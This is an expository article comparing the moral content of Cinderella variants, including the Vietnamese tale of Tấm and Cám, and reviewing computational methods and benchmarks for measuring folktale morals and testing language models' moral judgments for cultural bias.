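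The Vietnamese tale of Tấm and her stepsister Cám continues long after the wedding. *Tấm and Cám (Vietnamese folktale)* (Lutz, 2021) follows the version that Antony Landes, a French colonial administrator, published in 1886. Cám cuts down a tree while Tấm is in it, then takes her place as the prince's wife. Tấm comes back as a bird and then as a bamboo shoot, and Cám cooks and eats both. Tấm then emerges from a fruit as a woman and returns to the prince. When Cám asks how she became so lovely, Tấm tells her to jump into boiling water, and Cám does. Tấm has the flesh salted and sends it to her stepmother, who takes it for pork until she finds her daughter's head at the bottom of the barrel.

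| Version | What the heroine does | What happens to the stepfamily | Who inflicts it | The narrator's attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ye Xian, about 850 | Leaves the fruit trees she was told to guard; takes no revenge | Stepmother and stepsister die | Unexplained flying stones | Doesn't call the deaths deserved; reports the neighbours' pity |
| Basile, 1634 | Kills her first stepmother | The first stepmother dies; the second one's daughters suffer only envy | The heroine, urged on by her governess | Doesn't condemn the killing |
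| Perrault, 1697 | Forgives her stepsisters and houses them | The stepsisters marry lords; the stepmother drops out of the story | The heroine, as a kindness | Praises her as "no less good than beautiful" |
| Grimms, 1812 | Takes no revenge | The stepsisters maim their feet | The stepsisters themselves, at their mother's urging | Treats them as frauds; adds no punishment |
| Grimms, 1857 | Takes no revenge | The stepsisters maim their feet and lose their sight | Themselves, then the doves | Calls the blinding a punishment for wickedness |
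| Tấm Cám, 1886 | Tricks Cám into killing herself; sends the flesh to the stepmother | Cám dies; the stepmother eats her | The heroine | Gives Tấm no penalty; has a bird mock the stepmother |

In the Grimms' later versions the stepsisters are blinded, which does not happen in the 1812 text. Even a specialist's summary can mislead a tester about this change. In *Professor traces evolution of Grimm fairy tales, starting with 'Cinderella'*, a VCU News article, Robert Godwin-Jones, a professor of German, says that the gruesome events at the end of the story are "toned down in the later versions". A tester who wants "the Grimms' Cinderella" therefore has to choose an edition and read it to the end.

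### Acts, circumstances and cultural markers

These versions differ in what the characters do, in the motives or circumstances of similar acts, and in cultural markers, the surface details that signal a culture. A test of cultural framing needs variants that differ only in these markers.

The acts differ most at the end, but characters other than the heroine also behave differently from version to version. Perrault's stepsisters mock Cinderella and make her do the housework, while Cám steals Tấm's fish, eats her pet and repeatedly kills her. The future husbands differ as much. Perrault's prince sends a gentleman out with the slipper, whereas the king in Ye Xian imprisons and tortures the man who sold him the shoe, and learns nothing from him. Someone who objects to torture would therefore judge the two husbands differently if asked whether the heroine chose a good one.

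Differences in circumstances are easier to miss. Whether the heroine has permission to go to the ball varies, even though the trip itself seems to be a fixed part of the plot. In Waley's translation, the stepmother has left Ye Xian to watch the fruit trees, and the girl deserts them as soon as the stepmother is some way off. Nobody forbids Perrault's heroine to go. Her stepsisters only tell her that people would laugh, and her godmother, the one adult who takes an interest in her, sends her. In the Grimms' 1857 text, the stepmother promises that the girl may go if she sorts a bowl of lentils, then breaks the promise. Tấm also has to finish a sorting task before she may try on the slipper at the palace, but her stepmother keeps her word. If a model rated Ye Xian lowest of the four, her neglect of the fruit trees would be enough to explain it.

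The remaining differences do not seem to change the moral content. The heroine wears glass shoes to a court ball in Perrault and gold shoes to a cave festival in Ye Xian. Tấm sorts beans from sesame seeds, while the Grimms' heroine sorts lentils from ashes.

Some markers do affect the story's moral content, though. Lutz explains that Tấm means "broken rice", which people eat, and Cám means "bran", which was pig feed in traditional Vietnam. A Vietnamese listener can tell from the names which girl to side with. In Perrault's French, the stepfamily's nickname for the heroine is Culcendron, which combines a vulgar word for the buttocks with the word for cinders. The English translation has "Cinderwench", a much milder insult that makes the stepfamily less cruel. Replacing Ye Xian's fish with a fairy godmother would remove a killing from the story.

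### Why Tấm might get a lower rating

Suppose a tester asks a model to rate how justifiable each heroine's treatment of her stepfamily is, again from 1 to 10, and Perrault's heroine averages 9 while Tấm averages 2. Perrault's heroine forgives her stepsisters, whereas Tấm causes her stepsister's death and feeds the body to the girl's mother. A model that rates forgiveness as more justifiable than killing would produce the same gap even without information about where either story came from, so the gap does not by itself show a bias against Vietnamese characters.

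The gap could even hide a bias in Tấm's favour. If the model would give a score of 1 to a French heroine who did what Tấm did, then its score of 2 for Tấm is lenient. The two original texts can't rule this out, because the French heroine doesn't do what Tấm does. To check, a tester would have to rewrite the stories so that each ending appears with each set of cultural markers.

Perrault's stepsisters are unkind and then apologise, while Cám has murdered Tấm and shows no remorse. A reader who believes in retribution may therefore think Tấm's revenge more justified than the same revenge by Perrault's heroine would be. Tấm's revenge lowers her rating and the provocation raises it, by unknown amounts, so equal ratings for the two heroines wouldn't show that the model was free of cultural bias.

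The 1812 and 1857 Grimm editions have the same editors, language and country, but the stepsisters are blinded only in the later one. If a model found their fate much less fair in the 1857 text, the obvious reason would be the blinding, not the characters' nationality. The same caution should apply when comparing a French version with a Vietnamese one, since a difference in judgment may again come from the plot.

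### Disagreement within a culture

The original ending, in which Tấm takes revenge, has become controversial among Vietnamese editors and scholars. Lutz reports that most texts now leave out the scene in which the stepmother eats her daughter. The Ministry of Education cut it from the textbook version it published in 2011. In most contemporary versions Cám still dies, and her mother then dies of grief.

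Editors who cut a scene from a schoolbook may think it too gruesome for pupils without condemning Tấm. Pham and Vo (2025) defend her revenge in *(Not Always) A Damsel in Distress*, an essay for the British Academy. They contrast revenge with "passive forgiveness" and see Tấm as a woman who moves from passive virtue to actively seeking justice. Lutz describes a nearly opposite feminist reading, in which the fight between two strong women is a patriarchal warning about the chaos such women would cause.

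These views come from editors and scholars, not a survey, so they don't show how most people in Vietnam would rate Tấm. They do show that a single "Vietnamese view" of her would be an average over people who disagree. Views may also differ between ethnic groups. Pham and Vo used language software to compare how Vietnamese folktales portray men and women. They found that women were gentle in the stories of the Kinh and Mường, who trace descent through the father, and more assertive or aggressive in those of the Chăm, who trace it through the mother. They present kinship as a possible cause of this difference, not an established one.

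Translation has distorted the tale further for foreign readers. Landes employed Vietnamese translators to take it down from storytellers and turn it into French, and somewhere in this process he swapped the sisters' names. Judy Sierra's 1992 English version keeps the mistake, so its murderer is called Tấm. A model trained on other versions of the tale might well judge the wrong sister. Sierra also changed what happens when the tree falls. In Landes's text the heroine dies, but in Sierra's she "did not die" and only turns into a bird. A reader of the English may therefore not count her sister's first attack as murder, which makes the heroine's revenge look more excessive.

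The label "Chinese" for Ye Xian is open to dispute. Beauchamp argues that the story came from the Zhuang, a people of southern China whom the Han Chinese had conquered, and that Duan, a Han official's son, recorded it from an outsider's point of view. When she visited the region in 2007, Zhuang scholars claimed the story as their own. Six local guides who identified as Han said they had never heard of it. A tester who labels Ye Xian "Chinese" and checks the model's ratings against a national survey would be comparing a Zhuang story with the answers of a mostly Han population.

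### Emotional highs and lows

*The Shapes of Cinderella* (Elkins, 2025) is the closest study to a moral comparison of these texts. It compares the emotional tone of Ye Xian, Perrault's tale and the two Grimm editions using sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative language is. Elkins divided the original Chinese, French and German texts into clauses. Three language models from 2025 (Grok 3, Claude 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus) scored every clause from −5 to +5 and gave a reason for each score. The models usually agreed to within a point, and Elkins settled the remaining differences herself. She then smoothed the scores into curves and stretched the curves to the same length, because Ye Xian has 112 clauses and the 1857 Grimm text has 315.

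| Version | Share of the story in negative territory | Notable low points | Notable high points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ye Xian | 48% | The killing of the fish (−5) | The fish's trust in her; the festival; the marriage |
| Perrault | 35% | Insults, including a stepsister's refusal to lend a dress (−5) | Cinderella's forgiveness |
| Grimms, 1812 | 54% | Repeated returns to the ashes (−2 to −3) | The golden dress; the fitting of the shoe (+5) |
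| Grimms, 1857 | 38% | The mother's death; the blinding at the end | The finished sorting tasks; recognition as the true bride |

The percentages are rough. Elkins also describes Perrault's tale as 69% positive, which would bring its total to 104%. The magical transformation comes near the middle of all four versions, but the tone around it varies a good deal. The tone of the 1812 text shifts between positive and negative throughout, while the 1857 text has long cheerful stretches between a dark beginning and a dark end.

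Elkins reads these curves as signs of different moral worlds. In Ye Xian, for example, the fish's death keeps the tone at −5 for seven clauses, while the father's death causes only a brief dip. She connects this to the value that people in Tang China placed on reciprocal bonds, and to Buddhist and Daoist ideas. Beauchamp also finds Buddhist influences but considers the story itself secular, and the Zhuang scholars she interviewed rejected Buddhist readings outright. A simpler explanation is that the plot needs the fish, while the story mentions the father's death only to leave the girl alone with her stepmother.

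The study uses only one or two texts per culture, so it can't separate a culture's values from one writer's choices. Its figures also give reason for caution, because the share of negative language in the 1812 Grimm text differs by 6 points from that in Ye Xian, written in China almost a thousand years earlier, but by 16 points from that in the Grimms' own later edition. Elkins notes that such similarities occur across regions and periods. She calls her results preliminary and reports no measure of the models' accuracy.

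She also writes that "we never see the sisters apologize" in Perrault's tale, but they beg for pardon before Cinderella forgives them. This error matters morally because many people would judge forgiving someone who has apologised differently from forgiving someone who hasn't, even though the story's emotional curve can look the same in both cases.

A low score also doesn't mean that an act is wrong. The stepsister's remark about the dress scores −5, while the discovery of blood in the shoe in the 1857 text scores about −4, though hardly anyone would think refusing to lend a dress is worse than getting a daughter to cut off part of her foot. The blinding makes the end of the 1857 text dark, but the narrator approves of it. Pleasant words can also accompany a wicked act. Before Ye Xian's stepmother kills the fish, she praises the girl's hard work and offers her a new dress to get the old clothes,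 which she needs as a disguise.

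## Measuring the moral content of folktales by computer

One person can compare six versions of Cinderella by hand, but a test with hundreds of variants needs a faster way to record what the characters do and whether each story portrays those actions as right. Researchers have tried word counts, paid readers and language models, which don't all measure the same thing.

The Vietnamese tale of Tấm and Cám mentions marriage, murder and the eating of human flesh. These topics are the tale's coverage, which would be the same whether the story condemned the murders or celebrated them. Its stance is the position it takes on what happens. The story seems to side with Tấm, because she suffers no penalty for causing her stepsister's death and a bird mocks the stepmother as she eats the flesh. A program that measures coverage perfectly may still get the stance backwards. Neither measurement shows what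 readers think of Tấm, since a reader can recognise that the story favours her and still think she went too far.

### Counting words

Coverage is the easiest thing to measure, because a program only needs a list of words to look for. Wu, Wang and Mihalcea (2023), in *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Human Values, Morals, and Biases in Folk Tales*, measured it in 1,925 tales in English. They count 27 cultures, although their charts list 31, one of which is the whole of Africa. Their program used the Values Lexicon, a list of 1,267 English words and phrases grouped under 49 values, which volunteers and paid workers in five countries helped build. For each value, the program counted the matching words in a tale and divided by the tale's length. A 1,000-word tale with 20 words about family would score 2% for family.

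The most common value across cultures was "social", followed by "society" and "relationships". But the words that count as social include "mother", "father", "house" and "live", so this may reflect little more than how often folktales mention families and homes.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the exercise with a dictionary of 2,103 words for the five moral foundations, which lists virtues and vices separately. Words for virtues were more common than words for vices, and words about fairness and cheating were rare. Chinese tales stood out for their authority words, most often forms of "order", "father", "master" and "emperor". The researchers linked this to a Chinese tradition of deference.

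*Probing Narrative Morals* (Mitran, Wu and Piper, 2025) criticizes the 2023 study's scores for authority because words such as "father", "emperor" and "servant" may only show which characters are common in folktales. Suppose a tale contains the sentence "The servant robbed his master and made a fool of the emperor." Its three authority words raise the tale's score for authority, although the servant shows no respect for authority.

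Reading the words in context supports the criticism. Morollon Diaz-Faes, Ribeiro Murteira and Ruskov (2024), in *Values That Are Explicitly Present in Fairy Tales*, compared 30 German, 30 Italian and 30 Portuguese tales in nineteenth-century English translations and checked what their value words meant. "Father" nearly always went with caring, and they found only one tale, the Portuguese "The Maiden and the Fish", in which it sometimes stood for authority. "Faith" meant loyalty, never religious devotion, and "patient" always meant someone receiving medical treatment. They also counted a value when the text negated it, so "not loving" counted as a mention of love. That is reasonable for recording which values a tale mentions, but it would invalidate a measure of the tale's stance toward them.

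Another early study, *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022), shows that differences in moral scores can come largely from words that don't describe actions. The researchers scored the sentences about each character in 624 fairy tales, only 161 of which came with a known culture. Female characters had slightly higher scores for care, loyalty and purity, and male characters for fairness and authority. When the researchers scored only the words for events, all of these differences except the one for loyalty disappeared, because the others had come from the surrounding nouns and adjectives.

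Wu and colleagues checked their value scores against people by comparing how 19 countries ranked on value words in their tales with how they ranked in Schwartz's survey of seven broad cultural values. Some matches were plausible. For example, countries whose people put more weight on enjoying life had tales with more words about wealth, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 means identical rankings and −1 opposite ones). But the strongest correlation, between acceptance of hierarchy and words about respect, was −0.77, and the researchers had expected it to be positive. Matching 49 values with seven gives 343 possible pairs. If the researchers tried them all, chance alone would produce about ten correlations of 0.5 or more in either direction, so the plausible matches are weak support for the method.

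### Asking about the main character

Language models can take a word's context into account, so Mitran and colleagues replaced the word list with a questionnaire. They applied it to 2,697 folktales from 55 countries, all in English and averaging 1,916 words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first identified the main character of each tale. A model then read the tale and answered questions that began "In this story, are the character's actions..." on a scale from 1 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant).

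| Foundation | Conduct that supports it | Conduct that goes against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Respect for authority | Disrespect for authority |
| Care | Care for others; responsibility to others | Harm to others |
| Fairness | A sense of fairness | Cheating or lying; selfishness |
| Loyalty | Loyalty to family; to a tribe or country; to another group | Betrayal |
| Purity | Following a moral, religious or cultural code | Cruelty; the aim of creating chaos |

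After these 15 questions, a sixteenth asks how the story portrays the character, from 1 (villain) to 5 (hero), to measure the tale's stance. Tấm would presumably score high for harm but still be rated closer to hero than villain.

Some items fit their foundation loosely. Cruelty, for instance, appears under purity, though most people would consider it a failure of care. A low purity score may therefore have nothing to do with defilement or the sacred.

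Mitran and colleagues checked whether the models answered sensibly by having five undergraduates from North America, all trained in literary studies, fill in the questionnaire for 50 of the tales. The students agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mitran and colleagues consider this normal for questions that call for interpretation, but it limits how well any model could do.

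They then compared five models, most of them from 2024, with the average of the students' ratings. GPT-4o had an average correlation of 0.59, and Gemma 2, a much smaller Google model, had 0.56. The other three (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B) had correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The ratings of any two students had an average correlation of 0.52, so the best models seem to do better than people.

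That comparison flatters the models. Averaging five people's ratings evens out their individual quirks, which makes the average easier to match than any one person. If two students correlate at r, a sixth student of the same kind should correlate with the average of the five at roughly:

r × √5 / √(1 + 4r)

The second column below uses this formula to estimate how a sixth student would do.

| | Two students with each other | Sixth student with the average (estimate) | GPT-4o with the average | Gemma 2 with the average |
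| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Care | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Fairness | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Loyalty | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Purity | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Portrayal as hero or villain | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

GPT-4o was about as good as another student at recognising heroes and judging fairness. It was much worse on authority and purity, where the students also disagreed most with each other. Mitran and colleagues suspect that these two foundations depend more on the customs of a particular culture. If so, the models were least reliable on the foundations that matter most for a cross-cultural test. Newer models may have improved, but someone would have to check their scores on these two foundations separately, since a model with a good average can still score poorly on authority.

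Both of the better models also gave the stories higher scores for moral content than the students did. On average, GPT-4o scored 0.35 points higher and Gemma 2 scored 0.94 points higher, which is a lot on a five-point scale. The students gave most questions a low score because only a few questions mattered to any one story.

The students and the model disagreed about a tale in which a spoiled princess takes everything her parents own and banishes them from the palace. Later she goes to live with a fairy, learns to work, and makes gifts for her parents in the hope of seeing them again. For betrayal, the students gave her an average of 2.2 and the model gave her 5. For loyalty to family, the students averaged 3 and the model gave her 1. Mitran and colleagues suggest that the model gave most weight to the banishment, while the students gave more to how she changed. Anyone testing models with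 folktales would have the same trouble with any heroine who behaves badly at first and well later, such as Basile's Zezolla, who murders her stepmother before the Cinderella plot begins.

The model also gave the princess a score of 1 for disrespect for authority, even though she had thrown out a king and queen. The wording of the scale may partly explain this. It assigns 1 to a character who "acts against this moral foundation", so a model that follows the instruction literally could give the lowest score for disrespect to someone who is very disrespectful.

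Before comparing regions, Mitran and colleagues subtracted GPT-4o's average excess for each foundation from all its scores. This corrects the general level of the scores, but not errors that vary by culture. If the model exaggerates the role of authority by one point in Chinese tales and not at all in Norwegian ones, subtracting the same amount from both leaves a false one-point gap between them. Fifty tales are too few to look for such errors in each of nine regions. The correction also moves every score toward the readings of five North Americans, who may themselves misread a tale from elsewhere.

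With those reservations, the regional results suggest that folktales have a lot in common. Almost all the tales (98.6%) involved at least one moral foundation, and 77% involved three or more. The model rated 55% of main characters as somewhat or very positive and 26% as neutral, and regions did not differ significantly in how positively their tales portrayed characters. Virtues did not consistently outweigh vices, although they had in the word counts of Wu and colleagues.

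About a third of the regional average scores differed significantly from the world average. Asian tales scored high for four of the five virtues and Slavic tales for all five, while African and Oceanian tales scored high for several vices. Respect for authority was common in both Asian and Slavic tales, and in both regions it occurred alongside care and fairness.

The African figures are weak evidence that African storytellers care less about virtue. They come from 76 tales, compared with 603 in the Germanic group, and Mitran and colleagues warn that their collection may not represent any one region. The researchers also didn't match the tales by type. If the African tales include more stories about tricksters and the Slavic ones more about loyal sons, the averages will differ even if tellers in both places would handle the same plot alike. Scores on the five foundations may also not be independent.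 A brother who poisons his brother scores for harm, betrayal and cruelty, and in a short tale that one act may determine most of the answers.

### What happens to tricksters

Outcomes can also show a story's stance. If people who cheat in a society's stories usually end badly, the stories seem to convey disapproval of cheating. The economists Michalopoulos and Xue (2019) measured this in *Folklore* using Yuri Berezkin's catalogue, which shows where each of 2,564 motifs occurs among the traditions of 958 societies. Berezkin describes each motif in a sentence or two without trying to infer a moral, so words such as "honesty" and "courage" rarely appear.

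Michalopoulos and Xue first let a program search thousands of groups of related words for any that predict how trusting a country's people are today. For one survey of trust, it picked "oblige", which makes some sense, but also "monthly" and "sting". For another survey, it picked different words. They concluded that counting words can't capture whether a plot encourages or discourages an act.

The researchers therefore used word searches only to find the motifs, and paid people to read them. They found 281 motifs by searching for terms such as "cheat", "trick" and "deceive". An average of fifteen readers per motif, recruited in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, decided whether the character behaved antisocially and, if so, whether the character got away with it. In one motif, an impostor takes credit for the hero's deeds until a powerful woman finds the real hero and punishes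 the deceiver. All the readers classed the impostor's behavior as antisocial and unsuccessful.

For each of 57 motifs, the readers' most common answer was that it involved no antisocial behaviour. In the other 224, the trickster succeeded in 46% and failed or was punished in 36%, and most of the rest left the outcome open. For each country, Michalopoulos and Xue took the share of all its motifs in which antisocial behaviour is punished and subtracted the share in which it isn't. The results ranged from 4.2 percentage points in Bahrain to −11.3 in Togo.

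People were more trusting in countries whose folktales show tricksters failing more often, and this measure alone accounted for about 20% of the differences in trust between countries. Countries that share stories also share much else, so this result could be misleading. But Michalopoulos and Xue found the same pattern among 6,554 children of immigrants in Europe, when they compared people born in the same country whose parents came from different countries. This gives the trickster measure better outside support than the word counts have, because it links the stories to what living people say.

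The outcome of an act is only a rough guide to whether a story approves of it. A thief who drops the loot has failed, but the audience may be meant to laugh with him. Ye Xian's stepmother is killed by flying stones, but the neighbours feel sorry for her.

The catalogue also ignores differences between variants. It lists The Kind and the Unkind Girls as a single motif found in 169 traditions, although folklorists have compared 700 variants from Europe alone. Every tradition with the motif gets the same score for it, even if one teller has the rude girl scolded and another has her killed. One of the project's two researchers acknowledges in LSE's *Folklore a window into the past* (2021) that the method ignores local context and so probably understates how much traditions differ. She also notes that collectors recorded most of the stories in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when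 colonialist and racist views may have affected what they wrote down.

Michalopoulos (2025), in *Ethnographic Records, Folklore, and AI*, proposed having language models, rather than people, read the motifs. Klemp (2026), in *What Oral Traditions Are About and What They Say*, did this for the whole catalogue and measured coverage and stance separately. Measuring one concept across all 958 societies cost only $0.03 to $1.70.

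Coverage predicted 65 of 88 variables in the Ethnographic Atlas, a standard database of facts that anthropologists have recorded about societies. But the coverage scores for different topics mostly rose and fell together, and a single factor explained 43% of their variation, compared with 15% for the atlas itself. Klemp treats this factor as an index of a society's complexity. A high coverage score for obedience, for example, may therefore reflect the society's complexity more than any special concern with obedience. For stance, the largest factor across 26 topics explained only 15.1% of the variation, so a society's position on one topic was much less useful for predicting its position on the others.

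To check the stance scores, Klemp compared the model's answers with human ones on two questions that Michalopoulos and Xue had also asked: whether characters who face a challenge succeed, and whether antisocial behaviour succeeds or is punished. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

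If two coders agree on 75% of motifs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5. The model's kappa was 0.64 on challenges and 0.49 on antisocial behaviour, the moral question of the two. Klemp's best benchmark for human coders is about 0.57, so the model beat it on challenges but fell somewhat short on antisocial behaviour.

Another 20 topics have no existing database to compare against, so Klemp ran the model three times and found reasonably stable results for 18 of them. Stability is necessary, but it doesn't show that the results are correct, since a model can make the same mistake in all three runs.

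### Testing a model with its own measurements

These methods could help a researcher find folktale variants with the same moral content. The danger is that the researcher might use a model to match the variants and then test the same model on them.

Suppose careful human readers would score a German heroine's disrespect toward her stepmother at 3 and a Vietnamese heroine's at 2. The model associates Vietnam with obedient daughters, so it overrates the Vietnamese girl's disrespect and scores both at 3. The tester therefore accepts the two texts as a matched pair and asks the model how justifiable each girl's conduct is, and it answers 6 for both. The model looks free of cultural bias, although it has judged the Vietnamese girl as harshly as the German one for a lesser offence.

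Adjusting the ratings for differences in content can hide a model's bias if the same model measured the content. Suppose the two girls did the same thing, but the model scores the Vietnamese girl higher for disrespect and then rates her conduct as less justifiable. The adjustment would attribute her lower rating to her supposed disrespect, so the results wouldn't show the bias.

Klemp's procedure is less prone to this problem than the questionnaire. Many societies share each motif, so a model that reads only a short description has few clues to any one culture, whereas a model that reads a whole tale is given the names, food and titles along with the conduct it is scoring.

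Measuring the tales with one model and testing another would help only if the two make different mistakes. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 come from different companies, yet both found more moral content than the students did. Models also learn from much of the same writing, so they may well pick up the same stereotypes.

The independent check has to come from people, as it already does when anthropologists use models to code descriptions of real societies. In *Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models*, Syme, Motos and Placek (2026) compared GPT-4's coding of ritual fasting in 56 societies with human coding. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared seven models with human coders. Two people coded each ritual separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, and the models did not do well when scored against the result.

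Human coders bring their own assumptions, and most of those in the folktale studies were North American. Michalopoulos and Xue suggest studying how readers' backgrounds affect how they classify motifs. Until someone does, a tester would be wise to recruit coders from each culture in the comparison.

The choice of question can also reduce the problem. When Michalopoulos and Xue studied how folklore portrays women and men, they decided against asking whether characters' actions were good or bad, because the answers would be "value-system dependent". The same reasoning applies to Cinderella. A German and a Vietnamese coder can both check in the text whether her stepmother forbade her to go to the ball, but how disrespectful Cinderella was to go is part of the moral judgment that the model is supposed to make.

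## What counts as a moral judgment by a language model

Researchers call several kinds of answer a moral judgment. A model may label an act right or wrong, rate it on a scale, choose between two actions, give the moral of a story, or explain its reasons. These answers can conflict even when they come from the same model, so a tester has to decide which kind to use in the folktale test.

### Five answers to one fable

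In Aesop's fable of the wolf and the crane, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who removes it. The crane puts her head in his mouth and pulls the bone out. When she asks for her reward, the wolf calls her ungrateful, because she got her head back unharmed. The moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

| Kind of answer | Question about the fable | Possible answer |
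| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Was it wrong of the crane to help the wolf? | Yes |
| Rating | How justifiable was her decision, from 1 to 10? | 3 |
| Choice of action | In her place, would you remove the bone or leave it? | Leave it |
| Story moral | What is the moral of the story? | Expect no reward for serving the wicked |
| Justification | Why was her decision wrong? | For the sake of a reward, she saved a wolf that will go on killing |

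A model that gave these answers would state the moral correctly but condemn the crane, the nearest thing the fable has to a hero. Another model could state the same moral and rate her decision 9 because she relieved an animal in pain. The moral is a warning about what to expect from the wicked and leaves open whether she was right to help, so a tester who collected only morals would find no difference between the two models.

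A model's choice of action can also be misleading evidence of its moral judgment. A model might choose to leave the bone in the wolf's throat because the wolf's mouth is dangerous, without judging that the crane was wrong to remove it.

### The early benchmarks

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a benchmark (a standard set of questions for testing models) whose answers are mainly labels. In its five parts, the model has to indicate whether an action is morally wrong, whether an excuse for not doing a duty is reasonable, whether someone's expectation of certain treatment is reasonable, which of two options is better for overall welfare, and whether a character shows a given trait.

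MoralExceptQA followed in 2022 with questions about when it is acceptable to break a rule. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted people's answers better when the prompt led them through the problem in steps.

MoralChoice (2023) presents a model with two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill". Its harder half has 680 dilemmas with no obvious answer, each in three question forms and two answer orders. Sauter and Schirmer reused the method in 2026, repeating every combination ten times and using the 60 answers per dilemma to calculate how likely a model was to break the rule. The models of 2023 were often close to undecided on these dilemmas. In the 2026 study, 19 of 22 models usually kept to the rule, and newer releases from most companies did so more firmly.

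These benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people relabel 500 ETHICS items. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of them. The people agreed with one another on 88%, so a better model has little room to score higher.

### Whose verdict is correct

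A benchmark that reports accuracy needs a correct answer to every question. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 datasets and finds four sources for their questions and answers: websites, scholars, ordinary people (often paid online workers), and language models. Most datasets combine several of these sources.

Many of these datasets overlap. In the survey, 27 of the 45 take material from another dataset or supply material to one, and most of these go back to three: ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101. All three rely mainly on Reddit and paid online workers. Four of the five parts of ETHICS came entirely from English-speaking workers in North America and Great Britain. Clausen and colleagues think some ETHICS items test common sense, personal taste or etiquette more than morality.

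Critics object most strongly to treating crowd workers' answers as the moral truth. Matching those answers shows only that a model agrees with the workers, so the critics recommend reporting "agreement" instead of "accuracy". Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgments, drew a similar criticism. Most of the judgments came from educated workers in the United States, yet Delphi's developers presented it as a possible future source of moral judgment.

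The folktale test avoids part of this problem because it compares a model's answers with each other. If the model rates a German and a Slovene heroine differently for the same act, the tester can report the gap without knowing the right rating. Clausen and colleagues favour tests of this kind, which measure whether a model's judgment of a case stays the same when the wording changes. They also cite evidence that a model's accuracy poorly predicts its consistency. A high score on ETHICS therefore doesn't ensure that a model will treat the two heroines alike.

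### Scoring reasons and accepting disagreement

Some recent benchmarks don't require one correct verdict. *MoReBench* (2025), for example, scores a model's reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning, at least 20 per dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential, and another language model checks which criteria apply to the reasoning.

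To test whether the criteria favoured one conclusion, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. The 14 models, all from 2025, satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically.

The low scores may be partly due to how the researchers posed the task. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, gave models the experts' task of writing the criteria. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' lists, while the same models' ordinary answers covered 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the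 models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

Writing a list may be too easy a task to settle the matter, though. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024, covered 81% of the experts' points. A long list can include most of the relevant considerations without showing that its writer knows how to weigh them.

Another approach is to compare the spread of answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) puts each dilemma to a model as many times as there are human answers to it, then calculates:

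gap = | share of people who answer "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that are "acceptable" |

If 60% of people accept the crane's decision and the model accepts it in 95% of its answers, the gap is 35 percentage points. A benchmark that counts acceptance as the only correct answer would give the model nearly full marks, even though the model's answers don't reflect the disagreement among people.

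Machidon and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave for their labels. For acts they judged wrong, both chose from ten principles, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. Overlap, measured as the number of principles both sides chose divided by the number that either chose, averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. People therefore agreed with models only a little less than they agreed with each other. The leading models agreed with each other far more, so asking three of them for reasons may add little to asking one. The researchers also point out that the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict.

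### Asking for the moral of a story

Benchmarks that use stories mostly have the model state the story's lesson. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise a story, name its hero and villain, and then state its moral in one sentence. GPT-4 also completed the phrases "is good behavior" and "is bad behavior". Despite the wording, it completed them with what the story taught, not with its own view.

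The researchers tried the method on 144 folktales, news articles, personal stories and summaries of books and films. For each one, online workers compared GPT-4's moral with two that students had written. GPT-4's won the majority vote as the most fitting in 68% of cases, compared with about a third expected by chance. But the workers agreed on individual stories hardly more than chance would predict, and they seemed to like explicit morals, so the result may partly reflect a taste for GPT-4's style.

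Hobson and colleagues collected morals for 1,760 folktales from 54 cultural groups and used a program to sort the morals by meaning. The resulting groups centred on themes such as courage, greed and deceit. When the program sorted the full texts, it grouped them by characters, such as kings, daughters and hens. Tales with similar morals can therefore have very different plots, so matching morals is a poor way to find variants of one tale type.

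*MORABLES* turned the task into a multiple-choice exam. It has 709 short fables, mostly from Aesop and other Western writers, each with its moral and four wrong answers. The researchers made each wrong answer in a different way, and the options for the wolf and the crane seem to include one of each:

| Type of wrong answer | How the researchers made it | Apparent example | How often GPT-4o chose this type |
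| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar characters | Took the moral of another fable with similar characters | Nothing is more valuable than liberty | 1.6% |
| Added traits | Put traits of this fable's characters into another fable's moral | Unity is good, and "ungrateful dissension" is not | 1.3% |
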